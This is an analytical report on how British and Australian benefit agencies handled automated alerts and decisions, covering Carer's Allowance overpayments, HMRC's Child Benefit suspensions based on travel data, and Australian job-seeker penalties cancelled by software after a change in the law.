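An alert that nobody opened within 187 days disappeared, unless another arrived for the same carer, in which case the 187 days started again. A carer who earned over the limit month after month could therefore have an alert that neither expired nor reached the front of the queue. Sayce heard of one that had been in the system for more than five years. When a caseworker opened an alert, she checked the carer's earnings as far back as 2019, so one payslip could lead to a debt covering up to six years.

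### Why staff investigated only half

The department chose this level of checking in advance. It justified the new service to the Treasury as a "Spend to Save" project, in which recovered and prevented overpayments would cover the cost of staff and software. The business case provided enough staff to process about 50% of alerts, because that would meet the savings target. The department's counter-fraud and debt division approved it, with little involvement from the officials responsible for Carer's Allowance policy. From 2020–21 to 2023–24 the department processed about half of the alerts each year, as planned.

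The project met its own target, but nobody had counted the effect on carers. An early telephone call might save a carer from a debt of several thousand pounds. The government's internal auditors later concluded that acting on alerts sooner would have reduced both overpayments and the work of recovering them.

In the department's defence, it regarded the alerts as a backup, because the law requires claimants to report changes themselves. The half it investigated was also a far larger share than before. Between 2016 and 2018 an earlier data-matching exercise produced an average of 3,220 cases a month that merited investigation, and managers asked staff to look at 380 of them. The average new overpayment fell from £1,471 in 2019–20 to £988 in 2023–24, which suggests that staff were finding problems earlier.

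It is harder to defend the choice of which half to investigate. In 2023–24, about 30% of investigated alerts revealed or prevented an overpayment. The following year staff investigated 76% of alerts and the figure was 29%. If the alerts in both years were similar, the success rate among the additional ones was about

(0.76 × 29% − 0.50 × 30%) ÷ 0.26 ≈ 27%

The alerts that the department used to leave in the queue were apparently almost as likely to matter as the ones it picked. This comparison uses rounded figures from two different years, but Sayce also doubted that the algorithm had found the most productive alerts.

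Alert backlogs are a distinct kind of failure because the harm grows while an alert waits. The person keeps receiving and spending money that the agency will want back, whereas someone whose new claim is decided late goes without money that the agency can later pay in full. The number of alerts processed and the amount recovered are poor measures of this harm, so an agency also needs to know how long its oldest alerts have been waiting. Sayce therefore recommended a maximum time for dealing with each alert.

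An alert system can also make people less careful. The department publicised its link to the tax records, partly to deter fraud. Carers who thought they were following the rules assumed somebody would have contacted them if the figures looked wrong, so they took the department's silence as confirmation.

### Warnings from Preston

Enrico La Rocca, a junior civil servant in the Carer's Allowance unit in Preston, had tried to escalate the problem before the new alerts existed. *How the care crisis was exposed at last* (Butler and Halliday, 2025) describes how he stopped Sir Robert Devereux, then the department's most senior official, in an office car park in February 2016 and asked whether Devereux knew about the problems with the benefit. Devereux promised to look into it. A few days later his office received a long note with 80 anonymised case studies, which described years of failings that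 had wasted millions of pounds and caused hardship to thousands of carers.

In August 2018 a whistleblower wrote to Devereux's successor alleging that the problems had not been fixed. That letter and complaints from members of parliament prompted an investigation by the National Audit Office (2019), which audits government spending for parliament. The office estimated that the department had overpaid £160 million of Carer's Allowance in 2017–18, or 5.5% of what it spent on the benefit. It also found that the department did not know how repayments affected carers or the people they looked after.

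The auditors also found that the department could delete a carer's legally required report of a change in circumstances before anyone had acted on it. In November 2018 the department had 104,000 reported changes waiting for attention, and it deleted documents after a fixed period, at one time 14 months. A caseworker who opened an alert years later would find no trace of a deleted report and would normally assume that the carer had never made one.

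The House of Commons Work and Pensions Committee opened its own inquiry in 2018 and reported in 2019. It asked the department to consider, case by case, whether to pursue debts for which the department was partly to blame, starting with those above £2,500. The department's most senior official told the committee that the new service would raise an alert "straight away" and prevent some overpayments altogether. The department also said it had given the service enough staff and money, although at that point it had a business case for processing half of the alerts.

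According to *Hailed as a hero and then sacked* (2024), the committee concluded that the failings might never have come to light without La Rocca, though it did not name him. The department dismissed him less than a year later and then rehired him.

Sayce found that the department had acted on some of the recommendations, for example by rewriting letters, but had never drawn up an overall plan. When she asked for the four internal audit reports written between 2016 and 2024, the department could supply only two. She obtained the others through the National Audit Office.

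### What the law allowed

Many carers work irregular shifts, so their entitlement can depend on how the department calculates a week's earnings. Regulations made in 1996 let it average earnings when they fluctuate and have changed more than once, or when someone's regular pattern includes weeks without work. If there is a recognisable cycle, the average covers one complete cycle. Otherwise it covers five weeks, or another period if that gives a more accurate result.

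For example, a carer might have earned £120 and £180 in alternate weeks when the weekly limit was £151. Averaged over two weeks, her earnings were £150, so she was entitled to the allowance all year. Assessed week by week, she was over the limit half the time and owed £2,129.40 for the year.

The regulations state that the department "may" average earnings but don't specify when it should. This gives the department legal discretion, and judges have disagreed about how to use it. A 2003 ruling described averaging as a matter of judgement that might have no single right answer. In a 2012 case, a judge of the Upper Tribunal, whose decisions bind the department in similar cases, held that officials should calculate earnings as they would have done at the time and need not predict the future. The department took this to mean that it could average only when looking ahead, and not by searching past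 earnings for a pattern. In 2023 another Upper Tribunal judge held that looking back did not obviously rule out averaging.

### How the guidance narrowed the law

In March 2020 the department issued internal instructions that set such strict conditions for averaging earnings that caseworkers almost never found a case that met them. Some told Sayce they had never seen one. The team handling earnings alerts did not routinely average earnings before deciding that a carer had broken the limit. It treated these cases as clear breaches, although under the law they were a matter of judgement, and then classed the overpayment as the carer's fault, which made it recoverable.

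Sayce could not establish why the department had introduced these instructions. It seemed to have written them without testing them or getting wider advice from its policy officials or lawyers. Caseworkers had raised concerns before the instructions took effect, but the department went ahead with them.

The instructions were informal policy, and the department did not publish them. Its published Decision Makers' Guide followed the regulations. Charities used the guide to advise carers, unaware that caseworkers were applying stricter instructions. The government told carers on its website that the department might average their earnings, but did not specify the period, and many assumed it would be a year.

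In its annual letter, the department asked carers to report if their income rose above the limit "each week". It maintained that the letter and its website made this duty clear, and that carers only had to report changes that took them over the limit and could leave the calculation to staff. But a carer who expects her earnings to be averaged cannot tell whether an extra shift takes her over the limit unless she knows how the department will average them. One health service worker had to repay about £300 of Carer's Allowance because of a £200 bonus received during the pandemic.

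Carers could ask the department to reconsider a debt, usually within one month, and then appeal to a tribunal. Some won. In early 2025, for example, a First-tier Tribunal judge averaged one woman's earnings over a whole year and cancelled her debt. But First-tier decisions apply only to the person who appeals, so caseworkers went on applying the same instructions to everyone else. The department sometimes chose not to contest a defeat because the Upper Tribunal might rule against its whole approach.

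The instructions also made the alert backlog worse, because staff who opened a 2019 alert in 2022 judged the old earnings by the stricter test. When the department began investigating more alerts in 2024–25, it was still using the faulty guidance, so the extra investigations could also produce incorrect debts more quickly.

### What Lumba requires of internal policy

The Supreme Court had explained the legal standing of internal policy in 2011 in *Lumba*, a case about immigration detention. The Home Office's published policy set a presumption that foreign prisoners who had completed their sentences would be released while it arranged their deportation. Between 2006 and 2008, its officials secretly followed another policy and detained almost all of them. Two of the detained men, Walumba Lumba and Kadian Mighty, sued for false imprisonment, and a majority of the court held that their detention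 had been unlawful.

In the leading judgment, Lord Dyson set out several principles. Officials must follow a published policy unless they have a good reason to depart from it, and an unpublished policy must not contradict a published one. No policy may be so rigid that it rules out exceptions. An agency must publish enough of its policy for the people affected to argue their case before it decides. These principles do not turn internal guidance into law.

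The 2020 instructions closely fit this description of an improper policy. The department had not published them, they conflicted with the published guide, and they left almost no room for averaging. Publishing them would have let charities and lawyers spot the conflict years earlier, but that alone would not have made them proper, because guidance cannot take away a power that regulations confer.

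*Lumba* also limits what follows from such a finding. The court awarded the two men only £1 each because the Home Office would have detained them even if it had applied its published policy. Similarly, if a carer's average earnings were also above the limit, a caseworker applying the law correctly would have reached the same result. Proving that the guidance was wrong therefore does not show how many debts were wrong, so somebody has to recalculate them.

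### The Sayce review and the government's reply

Sayce concluded that unclear rules and poor administration, rather than widespread carelessness among carers, had caused the high rate of overpayments. She blamed a lack of attention from ministers and senior officials, and a division of work that let one team make decisions without learning how they affected another. The department's heavy use of penalties also supported her conclusion. In 2024–25, people claiming Carer's Allowance received 46% of the civil penalties it issued across all benefits.

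She did not recommend cancelling every debt, though many campaigners wanted that. More than a hundred organisations had asked the government to write off large debts where it could have warned the carer sooner. She thought neither the harshness of the limit nor the slow handling of alerts was reason enough to cancel a debt, because parliament had set the limit and carers still had a duty to report. Her test was whether the carer had been unable to comply, rather than had simply not done so. A carer who never mentioned a new full-time job would still owe the money, but one whose irregular earnings the department had failed to average would not.

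This distinction is fair to carers who gave up shifts to stay within the limit, but it is difficult to apply. The department recorded both kinds of debt as "earnings over the limit", so it could not use that heading to tell them apart. Sayce left the department to choose between checking cases individually, which would be slow, and cancelling whole groups of debts, which would be quicker but would forgive some that were properly due.

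The government published Sayce's report in November 2025 together with its reply, DWP's *Government Response to the Independent Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments* (2025). The government accepted 38 of her 40 recommendations in full or in part and admitted that DWP's averaging guidance had not reflected the law between 2015 and summer 2025. That period began before the March 2020 instructions that Sayce had identified as faulty, but after 2012, the date from which she wanted the department to take responsibility for averaging errors.

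Carers can deduct costs that are strictly necessary for their work, such as travel between clients. Sayce thought the rules on this were as unclear as those on averaging, but ministers disagreed, and the department left expenses out of its plan to reassess debts. It also rejected a full audit of how it ran the benefit, saying that parliament, the National Audit Office and Sayce had already examined it. That is a weak reason, since Sayce had proposed the audit because earlier inquiries, including her own, had looked at only part of the operation.

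By then the department had already replaced the guidance and obtained funding to investigate every alert, including the backlog. It was also testing text messages to carers who might be about to exceed the limit. The benefit's main computer system, which dates from 1997, was harder to change. Staff still copied information between programs by hand, and the department expected a full rebuild to take several years.

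The old systems also left many carers with debts that other benefits should have largely offset. About 70% of people on Carer's Allowance also receive Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people on low incomes, or another means-tested benefit. Universal Credit falls by a pound for every pound of Carer's Allowance, so a carer who loses the allowance for a past period is usually owed extra Universal Credit for the same months. The two systems did not exchange this information, and some carers repaid Carer's Allowance without ever receiving the Universal Credit they were owed. DWP expects to start work on automatic offsetting in 2027–28 at the earliest, and was considering a manual workaround in the meantime.

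### Reassessing 200,000 cases

The reassessment began on 13 April 2026. The department expected to review more than 200,000 cases and to reduce, cancel or refund debts for around 25,000 carers, according to the ministerial statement in UK Parliament's *Progress on responding to the recommendations from the Independent Review* (2026). That is roughly one case in eight, if each carer has one case. The government provided £75 million over three financial years.

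The exercise covers overpayments between 10 April 2015 and 2 September 2025. Most carers do not need to apply because the department still has their records. It has deleted the data for older cases, and planned to open an online form for them in late 2026. Richmond Carers' *Unpaid carers impacted by unclear guidance to have debts cancelled* (2026) mentions November as a possible date. If the department cancels a debt, it will also refund any penalty attached to it.

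Having the department go through the files itself is better than waiting for complaints, because a carer who never knew about averaging has no reason to complain. But the people with the oldest debts have to come forward, and they are the least likely to have kept their payslips. The responsible minister, Sir Stephen Timms, repeated in an answer of 19 October 2026, published as UK Parliament's *Carer's Allowance* (2026), that most people don't need to do anything and that the department would contact them if it needed more information. He gave no figure for completed cases.

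### Debts issued in the meantime

The department kept issuing demands while it prepared the reassessment. In a March 2026 letter to Timms, *Carers Allowance* (2026), the Work and Pensions Committee accused the department of still pursuing carers under guidance it knew was wrong. The committee asked what the department gained by issuing demands it might soon have to cancel. It quoted Helen Walker, chief executive of Carers UK, who said staff could have decided these cases under the new guidance from the start.

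Timms had given the department's reasons a few weeks earlier, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Carer's Allowance* (2026). He said that the Sayce review did not replace legal proceedings or prevent normal work, and that the department had to balance fairness to carers against its duty to taxpayers. He added that it would go on recovering overpayments during the reassessment. The committee replied that the government should have said this openly when it accepted the review's findings. Benefits and Work, a site that campaigns for claimants, made a similar complaint in April in *DWP continues to persecute carers even as it begins overpayments review* and reported that the reassessment would take about two years.

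The department's argument is reasonable for existing debts as a group. The department estimates that most of them will be upheld on reassessment, and a general pause would have delayed the recovery of money that people do owe. But it could have paused recovery for carers with visibly irregular earnings, who were the most likely to have been wronged. The argument fails for new decisions, because applying the correct rule protects taxpayers just as well, and after November 2025 the department could no longer claim that it didn't know which rule was correct.

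Until the earnings limit changes, carers who exceed it slightly will still lose a whole week's allowance. In its October 2026 budget, the government announced a taper, which reduces the payment gradually as earnings rise. Lanyon (2026), in *End to Carer's Allowance cliff edge announced in Autumn Budget 2026*, reports that it will apply in England and Wales from 2030–31. A carer who earns £1 over the limit would then lose only part of the allowance, and leaving an alert uninvestigated for a year would do far less harm.

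## Britain's Child Benefit: a check dropped after the pilot

The DWP left half of its earnings alerts uninvestigated. Britain's tax authority, HMRC, made the opposite mistake with Child Benefit by acting on alerts before checking them. Between August and October 2025 it stopped payments to 23,794 families because travel records suggested that a parent had left the country, and only then asked for evidence. By July 2026 it had confirmed that about 14,400 of them were entitled to the money, according to a letter from HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), to parliament's Treasury Committee. HMRC had piloted the scheme a year earlier with a check that would have spared thousands of these families, but removed the check before the rollout.

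Child Benefit goes to about 6.9 million families and cost £13.3 billion in 2024–25. At 2026–27 rates it pays £27.05 a week for the first child and £17.90 for each further child. Claimants must live in the UK, with some exceptions. HMRC may have no contact with a family between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday, so parents who emigrate without telling it can go on receiving the benefit for years. HMRC originally estimated this loss at £10 million to £30 million a year, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), the fullest account of the scheme.

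### Why a missing return flight looks like emigration

The matching worked like this:

1. HMRC sent the Home Office, which runs Britain's borders, claimants' names, dates of birth, addresses and National Insurance numbers.
2. The Home Office looked for the same people in the passenger details that airlines submit before departure.
3. It sent back the names of those who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks.
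4. HMRC removed some obvious mismatches, such as claimants who had died or were already under investigation.
5. For the rest, staff opened an enquiry, suspended payment and wrote to the claimant.

The matching treated an outward flight with no flight back as a sign of a long absence, without evidence that anybody was living abroad. Britain does not collect border-control data on people leaving, and its data on arrivals was not on the systems the Home Office uses to share data.

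That inference can be wrong about either the departure or the return. Airlines submit passenger details in advance, so someone who cancels at the last minute or misses the plane still appears to have left. Someone who did leave may come home by ferry or through the Channel Tunnel, or fly to Dublin and drive to Belfast. The pilot and the first rollout used only flight data, in which all these people looked the same as a family that had emigrated. The Home Office had told HMRC that it could use the data to start an enquiry but not to establish where someone lived.

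### The 2024 pilot

HMRC and the Home Office shared the data under the Digital Economy Act, which requires a pilot first. From March to December 2024 they tried the matching on a random sample of 200,000 claimants and got 4,262 matches. Experienced compliance staff then looked each person up in Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers report wages and deduct tax. If the records showed continuing work in the UK, HMRC dropped the case without contacting the family. This payroll check removed 527 matches, or 12%, and other checks removed 79.

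HMRC suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 claimants and found 61% of them ineligible, compared with 50% in its other Child Benefit enquiries. It took this as confirmation that suspending first was justified. But the other 39%, 1,411 families, lost payments they were entitled to. The 61% also reflects the combined results of the travel data and the payroll check. It falls to 54% when the cases removed by the payroll check are included.

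### Three changes before the rollout

| | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Travel records searched | Previous 12 months | Previous five years |
| Payroll check | Before suspension | At the end of the enquiry |
| Form for travellers to Europe | 14 questions on 5 pages | 73 questions on 14 pages |
| Suspension | Immediate | Immediate |
| Families suspended | 3,656 | 23,794 |
| Share found ineligible | 61% | 39% by July 2026 |

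HMRC moved the payroll check to the end of an enquiry because it was short of skilled staff. Reading the records takes judgement, since a workplace pension can resemble wages and a company director can draw a British salary from abroad. HMRC had planned to use experienced staff from its tax credits work, but they were not available in time, so it used temporary staff and decided that the check was too hard for them. After the move, the check could still stop HMRC from wrongly ending a claim, but not from wrongly suspending one.

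HMRC had a sensible reason for the longer form, since the pilot had shown that it needed more information about people covered by the Withdrawal Agreement, Britain's exit treaty with the European Union. Some of them can claim Child Benefit while living in Europe. But HMRC sent the form to everyone whose recorded trip was to the European Economic Area, whatever their nationality, and did not test it first. HMRC also asked for travel tickets, bank statements, a letter from the child's school and a summary of medical records.

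Nobody at HMRC decided on the five-year search. HMRC did not notice it until after the rollout had begun, because the share of claimants with a match had stayed about the same.

### Who approved the changes

Operations staff, analysts and policy staff agreed at a workshop in May 2025 to move the payroll check and lengthen the form. HMRC told the auditors that staff had felt empowered to make these decisions at a working level. No senior official was responsible for the scheme as a whole, and nobody formally assessed the risks of the changes. In the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Marks gave a slightly different reason for moving the check, saying it was done to "streamline" the operation. He said staff had wrongly judged that the move would make no material difference.

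A cross-government board, co-chaired by the Cabinet Office and the Treasury, reviewed the scheme. In June 2025, a month after the workshop, HMRC asked the board to make the data sharing permanent based on the pilot, but did not mention the changes. The board recommended approval, and the Digital Economy Act register's *HMRC ‘Customer Abroad’* (2025) gives 21 July as the start date. HMRC regarded the payroll check as an internal matter outside the board's remit, and the National Audit Office found no rule that required HMRC to report changes made after the pilot. The board told the auditors that it would still expect to be told about major changes, and it now checks every year whether agencies have made any changes.

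The pilot had tested a combination of data, checks, staff and letters, but the board's approval covered only the data. Other agencies could easily repeat this mistake. A pilot usually has few cases and experienced staff. Such staff are the hardest part to expand, so a safeguard that depends on their judgement is likely to be dropped first. The agency then relies on the pilot's results for a process it never piloted. The auditors recommend that HMRC reassess the risks, costs and benefits whenever it cannot staff a scheme as planned.

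### A "remote" risk to families

HMRC's data protection assessment had rated the risk of wrongly flagging families "remote" and "tolerable", and the severity of the harm "minimal", according to The Detail's *HMRC deemed risk ‘remote’ before wrongly cutting child benefit for thousands*, which is based on documents the news site obtained under freedom of information law. A separate equality assessment predicted that less than 1% of recipients would be eligible claimants who faced a small administrative burden.

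One per cent of 6.9 million families is 69,000, so even that reassuring figure could still mean a great many mistakes. The more useful figure was the chance that a suspended family was eligible, which was 39% in the pilot. Besides dealing with the paperwork, a family with two children loses about £180 in four weeks of suspension.

HMRC maintains that it did not automate these decisions, because a member of staff suspended each payment. This was a weak safeguard, since the temporary staff suspended payments before anyone had looked at payroll records, the records most likely to contradict the match. Caseworkers in Allegheny County, by contrast, could compensate for faulty risk scores because they could open the family's records.

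The campaign group Open Rights Group argues that HMRC breached its legal duty to process personal data fairly, because passenger lists include people who never boarded.

### Calls came before complaints

HMRC had opened about 2,000 enquiries by mid-September 2025, when it began to increase the pace. The first sign of trouble was a rise in calls from affected claimants. Staff handled 403 calls in the week beginning 22 September, 1,131 the following week and 2,156 in the week beginning 13 October. HMRC had expected more calls as it opened more cases, but calls also rose relative to the number of open enquiries, from 4% in the week beginning 15 September to 13% two weeks later.

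HMRC saw nothing unusual in complaints, but it was looking at complaints about Child Benefit as a whole, where a few thousand angry families could easily go unnoticed among 6.9 million. It had no targets or direct measures for how claimants were being treated.

According to *Child Benefit*, a written answer by the minister responsible (Tomlinson, 2026), HMRC recognised the problem in mid-October, as members of parliament began to pass on constituents' cases, and told Treasury ministers later that month. The Guardian reported on 30 October that HMRC had sent more than 23,000 letters. On 4 November the chair of the Treasury Committee, Dame Meg Hillier, raised the suspensions in the House of Commons (Hansard, *Oral Answers to Questions*, 2025).

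By then HMRC had stopped opening enquiries. It restored a simplified payroll check on 29 October, according to a summary of Marks's letter to the committee in Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC to the Chair of Treasury Committee* (2025). HMRC was quick to pause the system, taking two weeks from recognising a fault, much less time than the Australian government took with its job-seeker penalties. But it opened 5,240 enquiries in the week beginning 20 October, more than in any other week. About 5,600 families, nearly a quarter of the total, had their payments suspended from that week onwards, when HMRC already knew something was wrong. It could have held these cases back with little downside while it investigated.

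Correcting the existing cases took longer. HMRC trained its new staff to do the simplified check and by mid-November had automatically restored 5,327 payments. It let other claimants confirm their eligibility by telephone and gave people four more weeks to reply. By the end of December it had resolved the cases of 93% of the eligible families, leaving about 1,000 still waiting. HMRC backdated the payments it restored, but it could not tell the auditors how long families had waited on average.

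HMRC had also paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people by April 2026. It cites the low figure as a sign that claimants' experience was not so bad. But people had to ask for compensation and show financial loss or distress, so the figure is weak evidence about the families who were simply relieved to have their money back.

### How much the missing check explains

HMRC was slow to abandon the pilot's numbers. In mid-November it told the Cabinet Office that the data exchange was working "as expected" and that it still expected to find around 64% of cases ineligible, according to The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*. The final share of ineligible cases will be about 39%.

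The auditors' figures from April 2026 make it possible to estimate how much of the shortfall came from the payroll check:

- pilot, after the payroll check: 2,245 ineligible ÷ 3,656 suspended = 61%
- rollout, everyone suspended: 9,010 ÷ 23,794 = 38%
- rollout, leaving out the 5,327 whom the later check cleared: 9,010 ÷ 18,467 = 49%

By this estimate, the missing check accounts for about 11 of the 23 percentage points. The estimate is rough because the later check was simpler than the original and gave claimants the benefit of the doubt.

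HMRC attributes the lower rate of ineligible claims to the telephone confirmations, which required less proof. That is plausible, but the five-year search probably mattered too. Two cases in The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data* show how. Sharna Vincent booked a trip to Portugal for October 2023 but was too ill to go. HMRC stopped her benefit two years later. She had worked for the same company for 30 years, so the payroll check should have cleared her. Jessica Paine lost her benefit in September 2025 over a work trip to Mexico in March 2024 that had been postponed. She is a self-employed lecturer, and the payroll check does not cover self-employed people. A search limited to 12 months should have missed both bookings. HMRC could test this by comparing the outcomes for recent and older departures.

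Northern Ireland had the highest known error rate but accounts for very little of the overall difference. HMRC opened enquiries into 826 claimants there and found 744, or 90%, eligible. Leaving out all 826 would raise the ineligible share for the whole rollout only from 39% to 40%.

Jonathan Athow, a senior HMRC official, told the Treasury Committee that the pilot had probably included only about 140 cases from Northern Ireland, perhaps too few to reveal the problem. But 140 cases were enough to reveal it if someone looked at them separately. About 55 of them would have been eligible at the pilot's average rate, compared with about 126 at the rate found in the rollout. HMRC had a reason to look because the gap in the data was already documented.

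HMRC ends a claim when the claimant does not reply, so its count of "ineligible" claimants may include people who were entitled. In January 2026 Marks reported about 1,100 confirmed ineligible cases and another 5,600 in which nobody had answered HMRC's letters or calls. He said HMRC deemed those people to have left the country. Early press reports that fewer than 5% of claims were wrong were misleading because eligible parents had replied first. The later total of 9,300 probably includes many people who never replied, some of whom may have been entitled parents who gave up on a 73-question form. By April 2026 at least 507 people had asked HMRC to reconsider after it judged them ineligible.

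### The revised process

HMRC started again in March 2026, with these changes:

- Claimants have a month to reply before HMRC suspends payment, and another month before it ends the claim.
- Staff do the payroll check before contacting anyone.
- The Home Office includes ferry and Channel Tunnel journeys in the matching.
- HMRC leaves out Northern Irish claimants who travelled to Ireland, and children born after the supposed absence.
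- The first form has at most 18 questions, and HMRC asks for two kinds of evidence instead of four.

At first HMRC opened only 50 enquiries a week, and a separate team checked the handling of every case. Staff telephoned claimants to ask whether they had understood the letters. By 27 July HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650. In almost half of the closed cases, the claimant was ineligible. That share may rise, because eligible claimants' cases closed sooner in the first rollout.

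An internal audit in December 2025 criticised the lack of senior oversight, and HMRC set up a group led by directors to supervise this work. The National Audit Office agreed with the criticism in June 2026. It recommended that HMRC decide how much risk to eligible families it will accept, and measure claimants' experience as well as fraud.

### What the scheme saved

HMRC says in its defence that the scheme worked despite the mistakes. The scheme found thousands of people who were not entitled to the benefit, and HMRC puts the gross savings from the first rollout at £60 million. HMRC had expected to save £128 million in the first year and £366 million over five years.

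The savings fell short because there were fewer cases than expected. HMRC had expected to find 20,475 ineligible claims in the first year, worth about £6,250 each, but it based its £60 million estimate on around 9,500 claims, worth about £6,300 each. A family with two children receives roughly £2,300 a year, so these savings must include several years of payments per family and are partly a forecast.

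The savings support using travel data, but not suspending payments first. In its November report to the Cabinet Office, HMRC said that suspension protected public money and prompted people to get in touch. If all 9,300 ineligible families had two children, paying them for one more month while they had a chance to reply would have cost about £1.8 million, or 3% of the estimated savings. Under the revised process, HMRC still suspends the benefit of people who ignore the first letter, so most of the pressure to respond remains. The case for dropping the payroll check is even weaker, because HMRC should keep paying most of the families that the check clears.

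The auditors urged HMRC not to let the experience deter it from trying new methods. Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, who chairs parliament's Public Accounts Committee, took a similar view, praising the pilot but calling the rollout "poorly managed" (Civil Service World, *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud*). His committee opened its own inquiry into how government should manage the risks of new anti-fraud methods and invited written evidence until 3 July (*HMRC’s anti-fraud intervention on child benefit*, 2026).

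In September 2026 Marks said that savings would probably fall short of the roughly £350 million the government forecast in 2024. To make up some of the difference, HMRC is considering searching a longer period of records for people who have left. It promises to exclude absences that ended before the family claimed Child Benefit and to avoid investigating the same person twice. The 2024 pilot searched only 12 months of records, so its results cannot show how accurate a longer search would be.

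## Australia's job-seeker penalties: new law, unchanged software

Australia's parliament changed the law to require a decision before an unemployed person's benefits could be cancelled, but the process stayed the same. For 27 months, software kept cancelling benefits without that decision.

### Robodebt

The cancellations came from Services Australia, the agency that pays most of the country's benefits. Under its former name, the Department of Human Services, it had run the automated debt scheme known as Robodebt from 2015 to 2019. The scheme compared the income people had declared while on benefits with their tax records. Entitlement depended on earnings in each fortnight, but the tax records typically gave one total for a whole year or job. If the person did not produce payslips, the software divided the total evenly between the fortnights.

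Suppose a woman earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost her job and spent the other half on benefits. She earned A$13,000 that year, an average of A$500 for each of the 26 fortnights. The software would count A$500 as undeclared income in every fortnight she was on benefits, although she earned nothing then. The law did not allow the averaging that Robodebt used to create these wrong debts. Britain's DWP also created wrong debts, in its case by refusing to average carers' earnings where the regulations allowed it.

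By 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal had ruled in individual cases that averaged income could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, and it kept averaging other people's income. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other people with debts were unlikely to hear of the rulings. The averaging ended only in November 2019, when the government was about to concede a case in the Federal Court.

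In July 2023, a royal commission on Robodebt called the removal of "the human element" a key factor in the harm. Two months later, lawyers warned the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) that it might be cancelling benefits unlawfully. The fullest account of what followed is *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies.

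### Demerits, zones and penalties

Most unemployed people in Australia have to complete tasks to keep their benefits, such as applying for a set number of jobs and attending appointments. Since July 2018, the Targeted Compliance Framework has set the penalties for those who don't. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the framework, and Services Australia makes the payments and imposes the financial penalties. About 70% of job-seekers have an employment service provider, an outside organisation under contract to DEWR. Providers help people find work but also report them for missing appointments, and these two roles can conflict.

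| Step | Who decides | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| First demerit, for a failure without a valid reason | Provider | The job-seeker moves from the Green Zone to the Warning Zone |
| Capability interview, after three demerits | Provider | A job-seeker who cannot meet the requirements returns to the Green Zone |
| Capability assessment, after five demerits in six months | Services Australia | A job-seeker who can meet the requirements enters the Penalty Zone; one who cannot returns to the Green Zone |
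| First and second failures in the Penalty Zone, without a reasonable excuse | Services Australia | Loss of one week's payment, then two weeks' |
| Third failure in the Penalty Zone, without a reasonable excuse | Services Australia | Cancellation, four weeks without payment, and a new claim |

A job-seeker who misses a job interview can go straight to the next capability review. To return to the Green Zone, a job-seeker has to meet every requirement for six months in the Warning Zone or three months in the Penalty Zone.

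A job-seeker can appeal against a financial penalty, but not against most of what led to it. Services Australia does not review demerits, and nobody can appeal against the result of a capability assessment. This comes from the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), a second report on the same events.

Suspensions are far more common than penalties. A suspension stops a job-seeker's payment until they get back in touch, and then they receive it in full. In 2023–24 providers issued 1.37 million suspensions to 734,220 people, of whom 6,895 also lost money permanently.

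### From "must" to "may"

Under the Social Security (Administration) Act until April 2022, the decision-maker "must" impose the penalty if someone had persistently failed to meet the requirements and had no reasonable excuse. The caseworker at Services Australia therefore only had to decide whether to accept the person's excuse. If she did, the payment continued; otherwise, she recorded a failure and the software cancelled the payment immediately. Because the law gave her no discretion over the penalty itself, automating the cancellation didn't take any away.

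On 8 April 2022 an amendment to section 42AF(2) of the act replaced "must" with "may", which gave caseworkers discretion. Even if a person had no reasonable excuse, caseworkers had to consider whether cancellation was the right response in that person's circumstances. For instance, the person might have missed a morning appointment but turned up later the same day.

Neither the software nor the procedures changed. Recording a failure still cancelled the payment automatically, and caseworkers did not consider the new question before recording a failure. The automatic step, which had been lawful until then, therefore became unlawful on 8 April.

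The Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-Making: Better Practice Guide* notes that Australian courts have not settled whether a person must exercise every discretion or software may exercise some. It advises agencies not to automate a discretion without independent legal advice, and to make sure that their systems do not prevent staff from using the discretion they have. The unsettled legal question made no difference here, because neither a person nor a program considered the job-seeker's circumstances.

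### Why officials changed nothing

DEWR's policy officials left the software unchanged because they thought the amendment merely gave better legal support to what staff already did. Caseworkers sometimes cancelled a payment, then restored it as soon as the job-seeker gave a good excuse, and the new wording was partly meant to support this practice.

The government stated in its explanatory memorandum that it did not expect the amendment to change any processes, which gives the officials some support. But the memorandum also described a power not to cancel if the penalty was "otherwise not the appropriate response", which covers much more than late excuses. The Ombudsman concluded that parliament had created a broad discretion, whatever officials had intended. The Ombudsman's reading is better, because the new wording does not limit the discretion to any particular kind of case.

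DEWR's lawyers might have noticed the conflict if they had known how the software worked. The policy team assumed the lawyers did know, and the lawyers assumed the policy team understood the new wording. The lawyers told the Ombudsman's investigators that the wording was never designed to support automated decisions. Nobody considered its legal effect on automatic cancellations.

Services Australia came closest to catching the problem. On 23 April 2021, a month before the bill reached parliament, it asked DEWR for more detail about the removal of "must" and called a discussion "critically important". After the two agencies met on 27 April, DEWR wrote that the bill was meant to support existing processes and that, as it understood the discussion, Services Australia would not be affected. Services Australia raised no further concerns and could not show the Ombudsman any record of its own analysis.

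This escalation relied on initiative, and it failed because the question went back to the people who had made the assumption. Services Australia knew that recording a failure triggered a cancellation, and it could have asked its lawyers whether that was still allowed. But the bill was large, the agencies were working quickly, and no procedure required anyone to compare the new wording with the software before the law took effect.

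The same amending act required DEWR's Secretary, the department's most senior official, to issue a Digital Protections Framework covering natural justice, human rights, transparency and freedom from bias, privacy, and accessibility. DEWR drafted one during 2022 and 2023, then shelved the draft after the royal commission's report to wait for a government-wide policy on automated decisions. The Ombudsman pointed out that the department could have issued the framework and revised it later.

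### Why the checks missed it

Both agencies had quality assurance. DEWR reviewed demerits and the records of people entering the Penalty Zone, and tested each software release against its business rules, the written instructions for what the system should do. Those rules still reflected the old law, so software that applied the old law passed the tests.

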